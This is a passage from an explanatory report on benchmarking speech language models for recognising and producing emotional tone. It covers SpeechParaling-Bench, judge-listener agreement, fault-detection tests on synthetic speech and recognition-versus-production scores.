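A lighter version of the test uses RAVDESS, whose fixed sentences keep the words from revealing the emotion. *Codec-SUPERB @ SLT 2024* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the emotion classifier reached 76.8% on the originals, 76.0% after one codec at 2 kbps and 59.5% after another at 0.35 kbps. The loss is therefore small at moderate bitrates with a good codec, and designing the codec to preserve emotion can reduce it further. At 1.5 kbps on IEMOCAP, *AffectCodec* reports emotion degradation of 5.3% for a codec designed this way, 9.1% for X-Codec and 17.1% for the general-purpose codec DAC.

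These tests measure the most a language model can learn from the tokens. Finding out whether the model then speaks in a suitable tone requires testing its replies.

### SpeechParaling-Bench

*SpeechParaling-Bench* has 1,001 spoken queries, each in a Chinese and an English version, and covers more than 100 features of the voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the queries, a speech synthesiser spoke them and the benchmark's makers checked them by hand. There are three types of task:

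- Control of a feature. The model reads a sentence aloud as instructed, for example in a whisper, with stress on a certain word, or in a "lively and mischievous voice".
- Change within an utterance. The model moves from one setting to another, such as from happy to sad or from a whisper to normal volume.
- Fitting the situation. The user says something in a particular way, and the model has to reply with suitable words and a suitable tone. The cue may be the user's age, emotion or attitude, or a sound such as a laugh.

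Gemini 3 Pro scores the replies. For each query, it receives the transcript, the relevant features and two replies in random order, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model. It compares the content, fluency and tone of the replies, then picks a winner or declares a tie. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so a model that does as well as the baseline scores 50%.

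The baseline is ByteDance's Doubao for Chinese and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio for English. The table gives scores in per cent, with Chinese first and English second.

| Model | Overall | Control | Change | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Realtime Voice | 70.8 / 31.4 | 71.9 / 28.1 | 54.1 / 22.5 | 58.2 / 46.1 |
| GPT Audio | 39.1 / 49.4 | 35.6 / 46.4 | 63.3 / 52.9 | 40.2 / 57.7 |
| Gemini Audio | 28.2 / 65.0 | 29.6 / 66.5 | 29.2 / 61.1 | 23.0 / 52.4 |
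| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 22.6 / 13.7 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 35.0 / 7.9 | 44.6 / 20.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 14.3 / 15.5 | 4.7 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 5.0 | 49.3 / 48.6 |

The ranking favours the baselines, because a baseline's score is a weighted average of its results against all the other models, including the weak ones, while the other models are scored only against the baseline. In English, GPT Audio scored 49.4%, so it did about as well as the baseline, Gemini Audio, in direct comparison, yet Gemini Audio has 65.0%. On changes within an English utterance, GPT Audio won the direct comparison with 52.9% but ranks below Gemini Audio, which has 61.1%. A buyer should compare each model's score with 50%, which marks a tie with the baseline, and ignore the baseline's own score.

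With that correction, the scores still show that a model's ability depends on the language. Doubao is well ahead in Chinese but behind both GPT Audio and Gemini Audio in English. Following an instruction about tone and replying in a suitable tone also appear to be different skills. Qwen3-Omni-Realtime almost never beats the baseline at reading a sentence as instructed, but it nearly matches it when replying to a user's situation. Part of that may be due to the content of its replies, which also counts toward the score.

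A reply can fail because the model missed the user's tone or because it could not produce the right one. The benchmark's makers examined 67 failed replies by Gemini Audio to Chinese situations and found that the model had overlooked the user's tone in 29 of them (43.3%). For example, when a user sarcastically called something "perfect", Gemini Audio replied that it was glad the user thought so. The 43.3% figure may not hold for other models or languages, since it covers only Gemini Audio in Chinese, which is not its stronger language.

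Some of the missed cues may have been hard to hear. *BoSS* (2025), another test of spoken replies, uses human recordings because synthetic voices do not accurately reproduce the muscle tension and altered breathing that come with emotion.

### Choosing a judge

Some features of a voice can be measured without a judge. Lin and colleagues measured volume with a loudness meter and speed in words per minute, and compared each reply with a neutral reading by the same model. Human listeners, a trained classifier or a speech language model can judge emotion and accent.

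The usual measure of agreement between a judge and listeners is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of clips on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose listeners find that 80 of 100 replies have the requested tone. A judge that approves every reply agrees with them 80% of the time, but p_e is also 80%, so κ is 0.

Lin and colleagues collected judgements from three crowd workers on each of 720 clips and compared the majority with two automatic judges.

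| Judge | Accent, κ | Emotion, κ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Both judges do well on accent but only moderately well on emotion. The researchers note that crowd workers agree with each other to a similar degree in common emotion corpora, so the emotion figures may partly reflect disagreement among people.

A classifier costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it can only choose from a fixed set of labels. Lin and colleagues' emotion classifier distinguishes nine emotions, of which they used four. It cannot be used to judge whether a reply is sympathetic enough for a caller who has lost a booking. A speech language model can in principle, which is why SpeechParaling-Bench uses one. Human listeners remain the standard for checking both, but they cost much more per reply.

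Developers can also train a judge on human comparisons. For *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two recordings was closer in emotion to a third. A judge trained on the answers matched people's preferences better than speech language models that were only prompted or a direct comparison of encoder vectors. The judge needs a reference recording with the right emotion, so it suits tests in which the tester already knows how the reply should sound.

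### How well automatic evaluators detect faults

A judge of produced speech should notice when something is wrong with a voice. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Naturalness* with 860 synthetic utterances and ten kinds of fault. They planted the faults, for example by making a synthesiser announce a dog's death in a euphoric voice. Three linguists marked each utterance as faulty or not on every dimension, and the final set for each dimension has equal numbers of faulty and fault-free utterances.

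The study covers two kinds of evaluator. Four are quality predictors, networks trained to estimate the average rating listeners would give a recording. Together they produce eight scores. The other four are speech language models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini.

The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between each evaluator's scores and the linguists' majority verdict. For a judge that answers yes or no and marks half of the utterances as failing, a τ of 0 means 50% correct answers and a τ of 0.46 means 73%. The predictor column shows the best of the eight scores on each dimension, which favors the predictors. The Gemini columns show results for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the transcript, first with a prompt only about how natural the speech was and then with a prompt about that one dimension.

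| Dimension | Planted fault | Best predictor score | Gemini, naturalness | Gemini, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic accuracy | Wrong sound in a word | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Lexical stress | Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Intonation | Altered pitch contour | 0.37 | 0.08 | Same answer every time |
| Sentence stress | Emphasis on a word such as "of" | 0.34 | 0.23 | Same answer every time |
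| Phrase boundaries | Break in the wrong place | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Speech rate | Unsuitable speed | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Emotional fit | Emotion that clashes with the words | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Expressiveness | Altered pitch, loudness and vowel length | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Speaker consistency | Voice fades into another person's | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Human plausibility | Glitches and distortion | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

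The quality predictors respond to glitches and odd speeds but hardly at all to mispronounced words or clashing emotion. The predictor score that does best on sentence stress has a τ of −0.62 on glitches, so it tends to be higher for damaged recordings.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of the language models and was the only one to detect clashing emotion reliably when asked only about that. Its τ was 0.46, measured on just 46 utterances, and fell to 0.30 without the transcript. When asked to score all ten dimensions at once, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini approved almost every utterance on almost every dimension.

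The linguists agreed less on intonation, expressiveness and emotional fit than on most other dimensions, so a perfect score on these three is unrealistic. But the faults were deliberate and usually obvious, and a judge that misses them will probably miss subtler ones in ordinary synthetic speech. The faults in emotional fit were clashes between a voice and its own words. Judging whether a reply suits a caller's mood is harder, because the judge has to consider the caller's voice too.

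### When the judge misses the tone

Using one speech language model to judge another is circular if both have the same weakness. A judge that missed tone would rank replies by their words and fluency, and the ranking would still look sensible.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, devised a test to detect judges that ignore tone of voice. They used a speech synthesiser to record the same sentence in two tones and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge receives one recording and has to choose the right reply from the two. Because the words are the same in both recordings, a judge that ignores the tone is right half the time.

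| Task | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Human listeners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, choose the reply | 65.3 | 53.8 | 54 to 72 |
| One sentence, match both recordings to both replies | 91.0 | 55.9 | Not tested |
| Conversation, choose the reply | 51.6 | 49.2 | 88 to 94 |

For these results, the judges were prompted to pay attention to the user's tone. The human scores exclude the paper's authors, who also took part. On single sentences, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the student listeners, who also found the task hard. In the conversations, the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on which. People found this easy, but every judge in the study scored close to chance.

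Gemini 3 Pro's 91.0% shows that it can tell the two tones apart when it receives both. To find where it goes wrong on single recordings, Miller and colleagues also asked it to name the tone and, separately, to choose a reply when the tone was given in writing. On sentences where it did both correctly, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when given the recording. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the tone. Synthetic speech is unlikely to explain these results, because the pattern of errors was nearly the same with human recordings.

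Gemini 3 Pro is also the judge in SpeechParaling-Bench, but its task there is probably easier because it compares two replies and reads a description of the relevant features, so it doesn't have to recognise the user's tone. It still has to hear whether each reply has the right tone, an ability that Miller and colleagues did not test separately.

SpeechParaling-Bench checked the judge against human listeners on 416 pairs of replies. The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation with the listeners' ranking of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. With five models, 0.90 means that two neighbouring models swapped places. These results support the broad order of the models and make it less likely that the judge greatly favours Gemini Audio. They don't show how often the judge and the listeners chose the same reply. They also don't show whether the two agreed on tone, because models with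 better tone may also have better words and fluency.

A more demanding check would work like this:

1. Select a few hundred replies, spread evenly over models, languages and features. At least three people rate each one without knowing which model produced it.
2. Measure how well the listeners agree with each other, as a realistic target for the judge.
3. Compute κ between the judge and the listeners' majority separately for each feature. A good result on accent says little about emotion.
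4. Give the judge pairs of replies with the same words in different tones, such as a cheerful and a sympathetic apology. Its preference should change when the requested tone changes.
5. Repeat some comparisons with the replies in reverse order, and look for features on which the judge always gives the same answer.

### Recognition and production scores for the same models

No published table appears to list both a model's score for recognising emotion and its score for speaking with a fitting emotion. The closest is in *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark that scores replies to emotional speech once for whether the words are suitable and once for the tone.

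| Model | Suitable words (%) | Suitable tone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.8 | 40.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 97.4 | 42.4 |
| VocalNet2-1.7B | 96.2 | 43.2 |
| Freeze-Omni | 81.2 | 46.2 |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 80.8 | 43.8 |
| VocalNet-ML | 66.4 | 45.9 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.83, so the models with the most suitable words tend to have the least suitable tone. This may be due to chance, because the tone scores span less than six points and the margin of error is more than four, based on the roughly 500 replies per model that the percentages suggest. It is much clearer that a 32-point gain in suitable words comes with no gain in tone.

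Suitable words in a reply are also an imperfect sign of recognition, because the model may have relied on the lexical shortcut. Combining a recognition score from one paper with a production score from another is risky too, since the papers may have tested different versions of a model. For example, LISTEN tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, while SpeechParaling-Bench tested two versions that Alibaba offers as online services.

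A tester can directly compare how well a model recognizes and expresses emotion by having it name the emotions in recordings and then speak neutral sentences in the same emotions. If the same listeners label both the recordings and the model's speech, the two scores share a standard. A model that names sadness correctly but rarely sounds sad when asked needs better speech generation, and more training in emotion recognition is unlikely to help.
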